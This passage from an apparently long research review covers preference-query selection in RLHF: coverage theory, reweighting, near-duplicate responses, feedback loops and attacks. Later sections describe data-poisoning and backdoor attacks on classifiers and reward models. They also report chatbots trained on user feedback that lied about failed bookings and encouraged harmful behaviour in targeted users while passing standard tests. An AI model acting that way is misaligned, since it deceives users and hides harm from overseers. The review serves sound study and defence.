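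The ordinary agent learned from the true reward, not from raters' judgements of its own behaviour. The experiment therefore does not compare imagined queries with on-policy ones, though it does show that people can judge imagined behaviour well enough to train a fairly competent agent. Rahtz and colleagues also assume that people can recognise an unsafe state. They note that some dangers come with little warning, as when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor and the only unsafe moment is when it lets go.

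### Two measures of success

Hu and colleagues' advice seems to contradict Reddy and colleagues' because the two groups measured different things. Hu and colleagues scored each policy on the task it had trained on, so errors about places the policy never goes didn't affect its score. Reddy and colleagues moved the agent to a new starting point, where the same kind of error was disastrous. One of the baselines that failed there drew its queries from the current policy, much as Hu and colleagues recommend. When nothing changed between training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, which fits Hu and colleagues' claim that queries about irrelevant behaviour are a poor use of labels.

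Neither study tested the strongest version of the other's approach. In one, the outside queries that hurt performance were old clips from the policy. ReQueST did not compare its imagined queries with a method tuned to recent behaviour.

### Coverage in language-model training

Recent theory describes the problem in terms of coverage, which is how well the data represents the behaviour that matters. Suppose a feature, such as a medical warning, appears in 1 per cent of the starting policy's responses but in half of the ideal policy's. The variance of the feature is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 in the data and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the ideal policy. Dividing the second variance by the first gives the coverage coefficient C, which is about 25 here. A higher C means worse coverage. If the warning never appears in the data, C is infinite and the reward model cannot learn the warning's value from any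 number of labels.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that online DPO can improve its own coverage. If each batch of comparisons is large enough, the updated policy moves closer to the ideal one, so its next responses are more informative. To reduce the error in the policy's parameters to ε, the number of labels required is roughly

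- C/ε² when all the responses come from the starting policy;
- the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε) when each batch comes from the latest policy.

Here R limits how far the ideal parameters can be from the starting ones. If C is 1,000, R is 4 and ε is 0.1, the first formula gives 100,000 labels and the second about 3,700, ignoring constants and some logarithms.

This strongly supports on-policy queries, but C appears in both formulas. The first batch has to come from the starting policy, and the theorem requires that batch to be large enough to overcome poor coverage. If the starting policy almost never produces some important kind of response, on-policy training progresses slowly at first.

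Kim and colleagues therefore also analyse a mixture in which half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses that they compute before training. They choose this distribution to limit the uncertainty about every possible response, including ones the policy would not write. With the mixture, two rounds are enough, and the number of labels depends on the number of features instead of on C. The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that rewards are weighted sums of known features. Computing the fixed distribution requires solving a separate problem for every prompt, which would be hard for real language models.

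Experiments show that the better source can change during training. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with DPO in two rounds. In each round, the responses came either from the current model or from a fixed public dataset, and the same preference model labelled both. The table gives the length-adjusted percentage of answers that an AI judge preferred to reference answers.

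| First round, second round | Llama-3 (8B) | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed, fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed, on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3, the strongest model at the start, did best with its own responses throughout. Zephyr did best when it began with the fixed dataset and then switched to its own responses. Phi-2 barely improved with anything, and its own responses often made it worse.

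Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model first needs varied responses to learn what raters like, and later needs good ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than those in the fixed dataset but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the fixed dataset. In the second round, once Zephyr had been trained on the fixed dataset, the Llama-3 responses raised its score by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for further training on the fixed dataset. The quality and variety of responses therefore explain part of the apparent effect of their source. Zephyr's own responses still produced the largest gain in the second round, at 12.5 points.

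They also propose a simple test for when to switch. The preference model compares the policy's responses with those in the fixed dataset, and training uses whichever source wins more often. This test picked the better source in most of their experiments. But with a different training method, switching Llama-3 from the fixed dataset to its own responses cut its score to 12.7, about half its score before any training.

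The better source also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy responses worked better for mathematics and coding, while responses from elsewhere worked better for open-ended requests such as creative writing and personal recommendations. Mixing the two could beat either one alone.

On balance, this work supports using the current policy as the main source of comparisons once it writes reasonably good responses, with outside responses to get a weak model started and to add variety. Most of the work concerns DPO, and Melikidze and colleagues found that what suits DPO may not suit a separate reward model. The experiments also measured quality on ordinary requests, so they provide little evidence about rare and dangerous situations.

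### How to split a label budget

A simple calculation shows why the answer depends on what happens after training. Suppose a share s of the policy's later use involves situations it did not meet in training, and mistakes there cost k times as much as ordinary ones. Suppose also that the expected cost of mistakes in each kind of situation falls in proportion to the number of labels about it, and that labels about one kind teach nothing about the other. The best ratio of outside labels to on-policy labels is then

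√(s × k / (1 − s)).

If 1 per cent of later use is unfamiliar and mistakes there are no worse than elsewhere, about 9 per cent of the labels should come from outside the current policy. If those mistakes are 100 times as bad, the share rises to half. Real reward models do generalise from one kind of situation to another, and only an experiment can measure how much.

Such an experiment would fix the budget at, say, 2,000 comparisons and take 0, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of them from outside the current policy. It would choose pairs at random within each source, so that the selection rule could not explain the result. It would test old clips and imagined trajectories separately, since Hu and colleagues' result applies only to old clips. Because Sun and colleagues found that order matters, it would also run each split twice, once with the outside comparisons first and once with them spread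 through training.

The researchers would then train a policy on each reward model and measure its performance on the original task and its rate of serious failures in new situations. A separate team should design those situations after the query generator is finished, so that imagined queries don't have the built-in advantage they had in the navigation task. People should answer the queries, and each split would need enough runs to detect rare failures. If taking 10 per cent of the labels from outside the current policy sharply reduced serious failures and barely affected performance on the original task, developers would have good reason to reserve that share. If failures fell only when half the labels came from outside, and performance on the original task fell too, the right split would depend on how much harm those failures do.

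## Can reweighting undo the effect of selection?

Developers with an unbalanced set of comparisons can change how much each answer counts in training instead of collecting new comparisons. In the earlier three-response example, B ranked above A when raters saw the A–C pair a quarter as often as each of the other pairs. Counting every A–C answer four times gives the three pairs equal weight again and moves A back to first place. Ackermann and colleagues also use reweighting to keep a reward model current as the policy changes, giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy is more likely to generate.

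### Importance weighting

The general method is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each answer by

weight = (the pair's share of the intended comparisons) / (its share of the actual comparisons).

Suppose 90 per cent of the pairs in a pool are easy, with an average loss of 0.2, and 10 per cent are hard, with an average loss of 0.7. The average over the pool is 0.25. If a selection rule takes half its queries from the hard pairs, the average rises to 0.45. Weighting the easy pairs by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the hard ones by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 brings it back to 0.25.

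Reweighting usually reduces precision, because answers with small weights contribute little. As a rule of thumb, the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By that measure, 1,000 labels split evenly between easy and hard pairs give about as much precision as 610 equally weighted ones.

Stricter selection requires much larger weights. Gleave and Irving's program kept only the top-ranked of every 16 random pairs. A pair in the middle of the ranking is kept only if the other 15 all rank lower, so it appears 1/2,048 as often as under random selection, and an answer about it would need a weight of 2,048.

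Reweighting cannot help with a pair that had no chance of being selected for comparison, because there are no rater judgments to weight. If nobody compares A with C, giving the other pairs more weight will not reveal that nine raters in ten prefer A. In the previous section's example about length, the starting policy wrote nothing longer than 150 words, so reweighting its responses cannot show that raters dislike 400-word responses.

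### An unbiased estimate from a biased sample

In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) worked out the correction for supervised learning in general. A selection rule picks M examples from a pool of N, one at a time. Training then minimises the average loss on those M examples as a stand-in for the average over the pool. Because the rule prefers difficult examples, their average loss is usually higher than the pool's, and the parameters that minimise the loss on those examples may not be the best ones for the pool. Farquhar et al. found that, of 15 highly cited papers on active learning with neural networks and images, two mentioned the bias and none addressed it.

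Ordinary importance weights don't quite work here, because the rule cannot pick the same example twice. The paper's simpler estimator therefore treats labelled and unlabelled examples separately. After the m-th pick, it estimates the pool's average loss as

L / (N × q) + (sum of the losses already observed) / N,

where L is the loss on the new example and q is the probability with which the rule picked it. The second term counts the examples labelled earlier exactly, and the first estimates the contribution of all the others.

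A pool might contain two labelled examples with losses of 1 and 3, and two unlabelled examples with losses of 2 and 6, so the true average loss is 3. If the rule picks one of the unlabelled examples to label, with equal probability for each, the corrected estimate is 2 or 4, which is right on average. If the probabilities are 25 and 75 per cent, in proportion to the losses, the estimate is 3 either way. Selection can therefore make a corrected estimate more precise than random sampling would. Nobody knows the losses before seeing the labels, but a good rule may come close to this ideal.

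Averaging these estimates over all M picks has an odd effect, which is that early examples count for more than later ones even under random selection. The recommended version evens this out by giving the m-th example a weight of

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1].

Every weight is 1 if selection is random or if the whole pool ends up labelled.

Both estimators are unbiased only if every unlabelled example has some chance of being picked at each step. If the rule never picks 5 per cent of the pool and those examples have an average loss of 1, the estimate is too low by 0.05. Most selection rules take the top-ranked item and give the rest a probability of zero. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either picking at random a small share of the time or converting the rule's scores into probabilities.

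These repairs can produce different weights. Suppose a developer labels 100 examples from a pool of 1,000, choosing one in ten at random and otherwise taking the top-ranked example. On the first pick, the top-ranked example gets a weight of about 0.1 and any other example about 9.1. The ten or so random picks then carry more than nine-tenths of the total weight, so the correction discards most of what the selection rule contributed. Converting scores into probabilities can spread the picks more evenly, which keeps the weights moderate but makes the selection less focused on the top-ranked examples.

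### A better estimate and a worse network

When Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data, the weights brought the line close to the one from fitting the whole pool. They then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using data in which some labels were wrong and some digits were much more common than others. The weights removed the bias from the estimated loss without making the estimate noisier, but networks trained with them did slightly worse on new images than networks trained without them. In variations on the experiment, including one with pictures of clothing, using the weights gave similar or slightly worse results than leaving them out.

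They attribute this to overfitting. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training loss too low, while selecting hard examples makes the loss too high. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only for selection can do harm. The straight line hardly overfitted, so it benefited from the correction.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*. A depth uncertainty network treats its number of layers as unknown and favours few layers when data are scarce, which should limit overfitting. In 40 runs on each of nine datasets, these networks did overfit less than a standard alternative, and on at least some datasets the selection bias was the larger error. Under this explanation, correcting the bias should then have helped, but it made almost no difference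 to performance on new data.

Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights remove some bias but add about as much variance. They also doubt that the two errors can cancel, because error from variance always adds to error from bias. They point out that the straight-line experiment used a nearly deterministic selection rule, which comes close to violating the assumption that every example has some chance of being selected. The two papers agree that correction seldom improves a flexible network's predictions, but they explain it differently.

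### The argument for leaving the data alone

MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, worked within a Bayesian framework, in which the way the data were gathered should not matter. The probability of a whole dataset, given parameters θ, is a product with one factor for each query:

P(query | earlier queries and answers) × P(answer | query, θ).

The selection rule depends on the earlier answers but not on the true θ, so the first part of each factor is the same for every θ and cancels out of Bayes' rule. The remaining terms count each answer once. By this argument, giving an answer a weight of 4 is a mistake because it treats one rater's click as four.

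The argument assumes that some value of θ is correct. MacKay acknowledges in his abstract that his selection criteria depend on a correct hypothesis space, which "may prove to be their main weakness". Farquhar and colleagues make the same objection. They add that statisticians still dispute the likelihood principle, which holds that only the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis matters.

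The weighting theorem of Pukdee and colleagues shows that whether reweighting comparisons is useful depends on whether any set of scores fits the raters' preferences. If one does and coverage is adequate, reweighting mostly adds noise. If none does, Bayesian updating still settles on a best fit, but only to the mix of comparisons the selection rule produced.

### What carries over to comparisons

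None of these experiments trained a reward model, but the estimators need little adaptation. The items in the pool become pairs, and the loss becomes cross-entropy on a rater's answer. However, the theory assumes a fixed pool. When the policy supplies new responses each round, the weights can restore the mix of each round's pool but cannot remove differences between rounds.

Reweighting may help a reward model built on a language model, even though such a model has far more parameters than the digit network. The reward model is flexible only in how it turns text into a score. A fixed formula then turns two scores into a predicted preference, so adding layers cannot make the model fit raters who disagree as they do in the three-response example. In that respect, it resembles the straight line fitted to curved data, where reweighting helped. This inference still needs to be tested.

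Some evidence suggests that weights can help reward models in ways other than undoing selection. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses a separate target dataset to learn how much each training comparison should count, and reports that this works on real human preferences. Its weights address noisy and mixed data sources, not an active selection rule.

Errors in AI judges' labels are another reason to correct for selection. Suppose a judge overstates the appeal of the longer response by 10 percentage points on half the pairs in a pool and understates it by 10 on the other half. The errors cancel over the whole pool. But if a selection rule takes 80 per cent of its queries from the first half, the judge overstates the longer response's appeal by an average of 6 points on the selected pairs. Reweighting those pairs to match the pool's mix would make the errors cancel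 again.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* addresses the problem when choosing comparisons. It estimates the judge's bias and the human reward together, with the help of some human labels, and favours comparisons that help tell them apart. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, this reduced the estimated loss from using the resulting policy by 29 per cent compared with a selection rule that ignored the judge's bias.

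### Near-duplicate responses

Restoring the pool's mix helps only if that mix was sensible, and a pool may contain twenty paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that this is normal for generated text, because a language model concentrates its probability on a few kinds of answer and phrases each one in many ways. The number of variants in a pool therefore reflects sampling and filtering as much as anyone's preferences.

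Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model is not robust to near-copies, meaning that adding one can substantially change the scores of the other responses. Their proof uses three responses, which can stand for descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. The raters fall into three groups:

- 40 per cent prefer romance, then art, then food.
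- 30 per cent prefer food, then romance, then art.
- 30 per cent prefer art, then food, then romance.

Each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, choosing their favourite over their second choice 91 per cent of the time and over their last choice 99 per cent of the time. Overall, romance beats art in 64 per cent of comparisons, art beats food in 64 per cent, and food beats romance in 55 per cent. The table shows each description's average win rate, counting a comparison with itself or its copy as a draw.

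| Description | Three responses (%) | After adding a copy of food (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 53.0 | 51.0 |
| Art | 50.0 | 53.5 |
| Food | 47.0 | 47.8 |

The learned scores follow these averages, so adding the copy moves art from second place to first. The raters' preferences and the kinds of answer in the pool are unchanged. Art gains because it does well against food, and the pool now contains twice as much food.

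Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to define. Near-copies are also a problem for Nash learning from human feedback. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies don't change its solution, but a near-copy can, no matter how similar it is to the original.

Procaccia and colleagues propose a remedy that first represents every response as a point in space, for instance with a text embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts lie close together. They weight each response by the share of the space nearer to it than to any other response. They then multiply the loss on each pair by the weights of both responses.

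In one illustration by Procaccia and colleagues, the space is a square with responses at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to the third changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, while the third response and its near-copy share 0.42. If romance, art and food each start with a third of the weight, an exact copy of food splits food's third into two sixths, and the average win rates return to 53, 50 and 47 per cent. The researchers prove that the change in the weighted scores becomes arbitrarily small as the copy gets closer to the original. The proof assumes that raters' rewards vary smoothly across the space and that raters have compared every pair often enough to reveal its true win rate.

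They then tried the method on actual text. The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated all three groups of raters. One dataset had 1,000 comparisons of descriptions about romance, art and food. A second dataset of the same size also included descriptions about restaurants, which nearly duplicate those about food. An ordinary reward model gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art the highest on the second, as in the table. With the weighted version, each topic's average score was roughly the same on both datasets.

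The experiment used a single prompt, AI raters, and preferences chosen to make the standard method fail. Procaccia and colleagues say that the experiment does not show how common the problem is in practice. The effect still occurred when each response appeared in only one comparison and a neural network had to generalise between responses, a case the theorem does not cover.

### Which mix is the intended one?

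A weight is the ratio of intended to actual frequency, so both corrections require a choice of intended frequencies. The estimators for active learning restore the mix of the pool, however that pool was produced. The correction for near-copies gives equal weight to equal regions of an embedding space. Halpern and colleagues note that the result still depends on the embedding, the distance measure and the boundaries of the space. For example, a curt refusal and a polite one share a single weight if the embedding places them close together, but refusals count twice if it places them far apart.

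Leaving the data unweighted is still a decision about how to weight it. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) point out that the usual information-gain rule doesn't account for which inputs the model will receive, so it may favour data of limited relevance. They propose a rule that instead measures the information gained about predictions.

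In the Paris example, whether romance or art has the higher average win rate depends on the target mix. Romance has the higher rate only when descriptions of food make up less than about 42 per cent of the mix.

A developer could give every kind of answer equal weight, so that unusual kinds have as much influence as common ones. Food then makes up a third of the mix, and romance ranks first. The ranking still depends on how the developer defines the kinds. Splitting food into restaurants and markets would give it half the mix and put art first.

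Weighting comparisons by how often each kind of request occurs in deployment makes the reward model most accurate on the most common requests, which favours frequent users and majority interests. A question that one user in 10,000 asks has almost no weight, even if a bad answer could kill that person. The developer can raise its weight, but must then judge how much the harm matters compared with other users' convenience.

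The remaining option is to weight by frequency under the final policy, so that the reward model is most accurate about the behaviour it ends up scoring. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* does something similar when it measures errors in the reward by how much they change the policy. But nobody knows the final mix of behaviour before training, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that optimising the policy can change which comparisons come next.

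In the Paris example, the option this target favours changes each time the policy moves towards it. If the policy writes almost nothing but romance, food has the highest average win rate, because food beats romance. If it switches to food, art comes first, and if it switches to art, romance does. Only a mix of about 42 per cent romance, 15 per cent art and 42 per cent food gives all three the same average win rate, and Nash learning would produce that mix. This target also gives no weight to behaviour the policy has stopped producing. A developer who adopts it accepts that the reward model may be wrong about such behaviour, including dangerous behaviour that might return in a new situation.

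Statistical theory can show how precisely the available data can estimate the scores under each of these targets. Choosing a target also requires judgments that the theory can't settle, such as whether a rare user's safety should outweigh a common user's taste, or whether two similar answers should count as one or two.

### What to record during collection

Developers can postpone the choice of target only if they keep detailed records of each pair. The probability of selecting a pair depends on the state of the reward model at the time, and it is hard to reconstruct afterwards. For each pair, the log should therefore include its selection probability, the other candidates, and the policy version or other source that wrote each response. Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier observation that datasets often remain in use longer than the algorithms that selected them. A later team with a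 different target could use such a log to compute its own weights.

Choosing some queries at random limits how large those weights can get. If 10 per cent of queries are random picks from the pool, every pair is at least a tenth as likely to be chosen as it would be under purely random selection, so restoring the pool's mix requires no weight much above 10.

Developers also need an audit set, a random sample of pairs from the pool, judged by the same raters and never used in training. With 400 pairs, an accuracy of about 70 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points. The set needs fresh pairs as the policy changes. It represents only the pool it came from, so checking a different target requires another sample or weights.

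To test whether a correction is worth making, a developer can fit the reward model with and without weights, check which version better predicts the raters' answers on the audit pairs, and compare how the two rank the responses. If the rankings match under every plausible target, the choice of target hardly matters for that dataset. If they differ, someone has to choose a target before training a policy on either model.

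When labels are too expensive for a large random audit, Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing test examples actively and correcting the result with their weights. No model is trained on those examples, so overfitting isn't a concern and the correction has little downside, provided the developer has recorded the selection probabilities.

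## Do trained policies or outside attackers exploit query selection?

Reweighting and audits can correct an accidental imbalance in the comparisons, but they are a weaker defence when someone gains from the imbalance. The same skewed data could come from an unintended feedback loop, an outsider who tampers with the candidate pool or the answers, or a policy that chooses responses for what the reward model will learn from them. The feedback loop is well documented, but researchers have rarely measured the damage. Outside attacks have worked in experiments, mostly against image classifiers and fixed preference datasets. There is only indirect evidence that policies deliberately shape their own reward models.

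### How training narrows its own queries

When a policy supplies its own comparisons, training also changes which pairs raters see. Suppose the starting policy writes two kinds of answer equally often, and the reward model scores one kind 1 point higher. Under the earlier formula, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/λ), so a smaller penalty λ lets the policy move further from where it started. If each query pairs two responses sampled independently, the lower-scoring kind soon becomes rare in the comparisons.

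| | Share of the lower-scoring kind | Queries per 1,000 that compare the two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 500 |
| After training, λ = 0.5 | 12% | 210 |
| After training, λ = 0.2 | 0.7% | 13 |

If the 1-point gap is a mistake, raters can correct it directly only when they see the two kinds side by side, and harder training makes such pairs rarer. The online method in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) limits this narrowing by penalizing distance from the original policy in every round. With λ at 0.5, the lower-scoring kind then keeps its 12 per cent share as long as the fitted gap stays at 1. If each round penalized distance from the previous policy instead, the share would fall to about 0.25 per cent after three rounds.

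In an extreme case, Oh and colleagues' Gemma-2B ended up writing only empty responses, so no selection rule could have found a useful pair to compare.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out that policy training can favour responses that a preference model overvalues, which amplifies the model's errors instead of averaging them out. For example, if 16 responses are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed around zero, the top-scoring response is overrated by about 1.8 standard deviations on average.

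Retraining the reward model helps only if it adds new information. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) proposes retraining it on the policy's latest outputs without new human labels. This adapts the reward model to the text it now has to score, but raters haven't judged the quality of that text.

The loop can be useful when it includes fresh answers. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses it to improve the reward model and policy together, because a fixed dataset covers only some of the behaviour that matters. Hu and colleagues' simulated robots also learned faster from queries about their recent behaviour. Any policy that supplies its own comparisons creates this loop, but the effect on the learned reward depends on which errors the new comparisons expose.

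### Which training methods exploit the loop

Krueger and colleagues tested which learning algorithms go beyond this and learn to shift their own future data when doing so raises their performance. Besides the number-prediction test described earlier, they used a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. Always cooperating gives an average reward of 0 per step, and always defecting gives −0.5. They set the agents to maximise only the immediate reward, so an agent that ignores the future should always defect.

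| Training set-up | Did agents learn to cooperate? |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the immediate reward | Almost never |
| The same, inside population-based training | Often, even when the population was updated after every step |
| The same, inside a second policy-gradient loop | Only when the outer loop added up rewards over more than one step |
| Q-learning on the immediate reward, with no outer loop | In three of five runs |

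Larger populations and more frequent copying of the best learners made cooperation more common.

The Q-learning result is surprising because the algorithm does not look ahead. Q-learning estimates the reward that follows each action. This agent usually repeated its last move, so it cooperated mostly after cooperating, when rewards were high, and defected mostly after defecting, when they were low. Its reward estimate for cooperation could therefore be as high as its estimate for defection, even though cooperating always lowered the immediate reward by 0.5. RLHF contains a similar correlation, since the current reward model was fitted to responses much like the ones the policy is writing now, but whether it is strong enough to affect training is an open question.

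The simulated news recommender shows the difference between a feedback loop and an incentive to change the audience. Users became more loyal when they saw articles they liked and less loyal when they didn't, so even an ordinary recommender changed its audience. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and its audience change faster. At accuracies above 60 per cent, it also caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, but at low accuracies it caused less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners pick up the incentive.

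These experiments are good evidence that changing the training method can reveal a previously hidden incentive. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers built the incentives into very small simulations and trained none of the learners on comparisons.

### Outsiders who target the selection rule

An outsider may find it easier to add unlabelled items to a candidate pool than to corrupt the labels. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) notes that developers review unlabelled data less carefully than labelled data, and manipulated a model by tampering with 0.1 per cent of its dataset. That model learned from the unlabelled data directly, whereas in active learning a planted item can do harm only if the selection rule picks it.

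Uncertainty sampling can make query selection easier to exploit. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, warned that the usual preference for uncertain items "plays right into the adversary's hands", because an attacker can plant items that are hard for the model to classify.

In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) showed that such an attack can work even when annotators are honest and their labels correct. They submitted images containing a faint pattern. Annotators ignored the pattern and labelled what the images showed, but the retrained classifier learned to associate the pattern with one class. In the largest experiment, planted images made up less than 0.1 per cent of the training data, but the classifier put other images with the pattern in that class more than 90 per cent of the time. It remained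 as accurate as before on ordinary images.

They also tested the human step on Amazon's labelling service, using their own model. All the planted images met the service's default criteria for human labelling, and 98.1 per cent received the label the attacker wanted. Annotators labelled ordinary images correctly 99.1 per cent of the time. A training method designed to resist small changes to images weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Filtering out odd-looking images is also a poor remedy, because active learning depends on finding unfamiliar examples.

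These results do not show whether uncertainty sampling was worse than random selection, but Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*. They tampered with 0.5 per cent of a pool of photographs, and each selection rule then chose a tenth of the pool to be labelled correctly. The last column shows how often the trained classifier put images with the hidden pattern in the attacker's class.

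| Selection rule | Planted images selected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9% | 16% |
| Smallest gap between the two likeliest classes | 36% | 30% |
| Highest entropy | 89% | 44% |
| Lowest confidence in the likeliest class | 96% | 48% |

The selection rule clearly made the attack more effective. Under the entropy rule, planted images made up about 4.5 per cent of the labelled data, compared with 0.4 per cent under random selection. When Zhi and colleagues forced every planted image into the first round of training, the attack succeeded 46 per cent of the time, about as often as under the two most vulnerable rules. The three uncertainty-based rules would make the same selections for a reward model, because with only two possible answers they all choose the prediction closest to 50 per cent.

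Selecting the planted images did not guarantee that an attack would succeed. With a different hidden pattern, the entropy rule still picked about 81 per cent of the planted images, but Zhi and colleagues report success rates of only around 10 per cent.

The attacker's advantage also depended on access to the target model. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the planted images using a different model, the uncertainty rules selected them no more often than random selection did, because the two models were uncertain about different images. The attacker in Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' study could not inspect the target model but could send it hundreds of thousands of images and see its predictions. Keeping the model and its predictions private should therefore make this kind of attack harder.

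Choosing a share of queries at random may also help defend against such attacks. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) reports that a mixed strategy, which does not always pick the item nearest the decision boundary, can defeat them without a significant loss of efficiency.

For reward models, the danger would come from responses with a feature that raters overlook but the model learns to reward. Outsiders could introduce such responses if developers collect prompts from the public or responses from other people's models. But these experiments all used classifiers with a correct class for each item, so it is unknown how well the numbers apply to preferences.

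### Attacks on preference data

Attacks on preference data usually target the answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added false comparisons to two public datasets to make a language model mention a chosen company, organisation or group positively or negatively. These made up 1 per cent of one dataset and just under 5 per cent of the other.

On the smaller dataset, an untampered reward model preferred the attacker's responses to the original preferred ones only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent after the attack. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72 per cent, so a routine accuracy test would not have detected the attack. In most of the experiments, one round of training the policy on the highest-reward responses could double how often it wrote what the attacker wanted, and further rounds usually raised the rate again. Training the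 policy and the reward model on separate data reduced this effect.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result for DPO. False comparisons, which made up 10 per cent of the data, taught two models a negative stance towards AI. Training still improved the models' scores on the benchmark the developers would have checked.

Estimates of how much preference data an attacker needs to poison vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data was enough to implant a hidden behaviour, and another in which reversing 0.3 per cent of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that an attacker may need to add many comparisons to mislead offline training. Both findings can be true, since changing what a model writes about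 one company may take far less data than controlling its whole policy.

These attacks did not involve an active selection rule, so they do not show whether one would help or hinder the attacker. A rule might never pick the planted pairs, or might pick too many of them. Selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement could also make the damage last longer, because it rarely picks pairs that all the reward models get wrong.

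*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that when a fixed program checks a model's answers, training uses no outside preference labels. Attackers therefore have no such labels to corrupt.

### Honest votes on chosen prompts

An outsider may be able to manipulate a ranking without giving false answers. *Leaderboard Hacking* tests what happens when someone chooses the prompts but lets the better response win. The experiment started with more than 100,000 public votes on 55 language models, then added copies of existing votes in the language where each model ranked highest. Adding at most 10,000 votes moved models up by as many as 15 places, with one model rising from 33rd to 18th through prompts in Hungarian. Some rankings changed after only 500 extra votes.

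This is strong evidence that choosing the comparisons can change Bradley–Terry scores even when every vote is honest. A single score cannot represent a model that is good in Hungarian and mediocre in English, so the mix of prompts determines how much each language counts toward the score. Models just below a cluster of closely scored models were among the easiest to move up, because a small increase in score carried them past several others.

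The votes were used to rank whole models, not to train a reward model. The number of extra votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the same attack would need far more on a leaderboard with millions of votes. One proposed defence is to group similar prompts and give every group equal weight, but someone must again decide which prompts count as similar.

### Policies that please whoever judges them

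A literature search up to December 2026 found no direct demonstration that a policy steers its reward model. Researchers would have to show that the policy writes certain responses because of what the reward model will learn when raters compare them. In the closest experiments, policies win approval for their current response.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained chatbots on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

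In another setting, users described problems such as addiction, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests of flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

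Attempts to prevent such behaviour sometimes changed its form. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the booking. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on harmful encouragement, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training set.

These results show that a policy can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of raters who reward the wrong thing. The experiment had no learned reward model, no comparisons and no real users, so it does not show a policy shaping a reward model. Most conversations lasted one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour significantly. Williams and colleagues also note that paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the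 person who will judge its response.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores them in training. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the reverse is true. They then gave each copy a task in which it could keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

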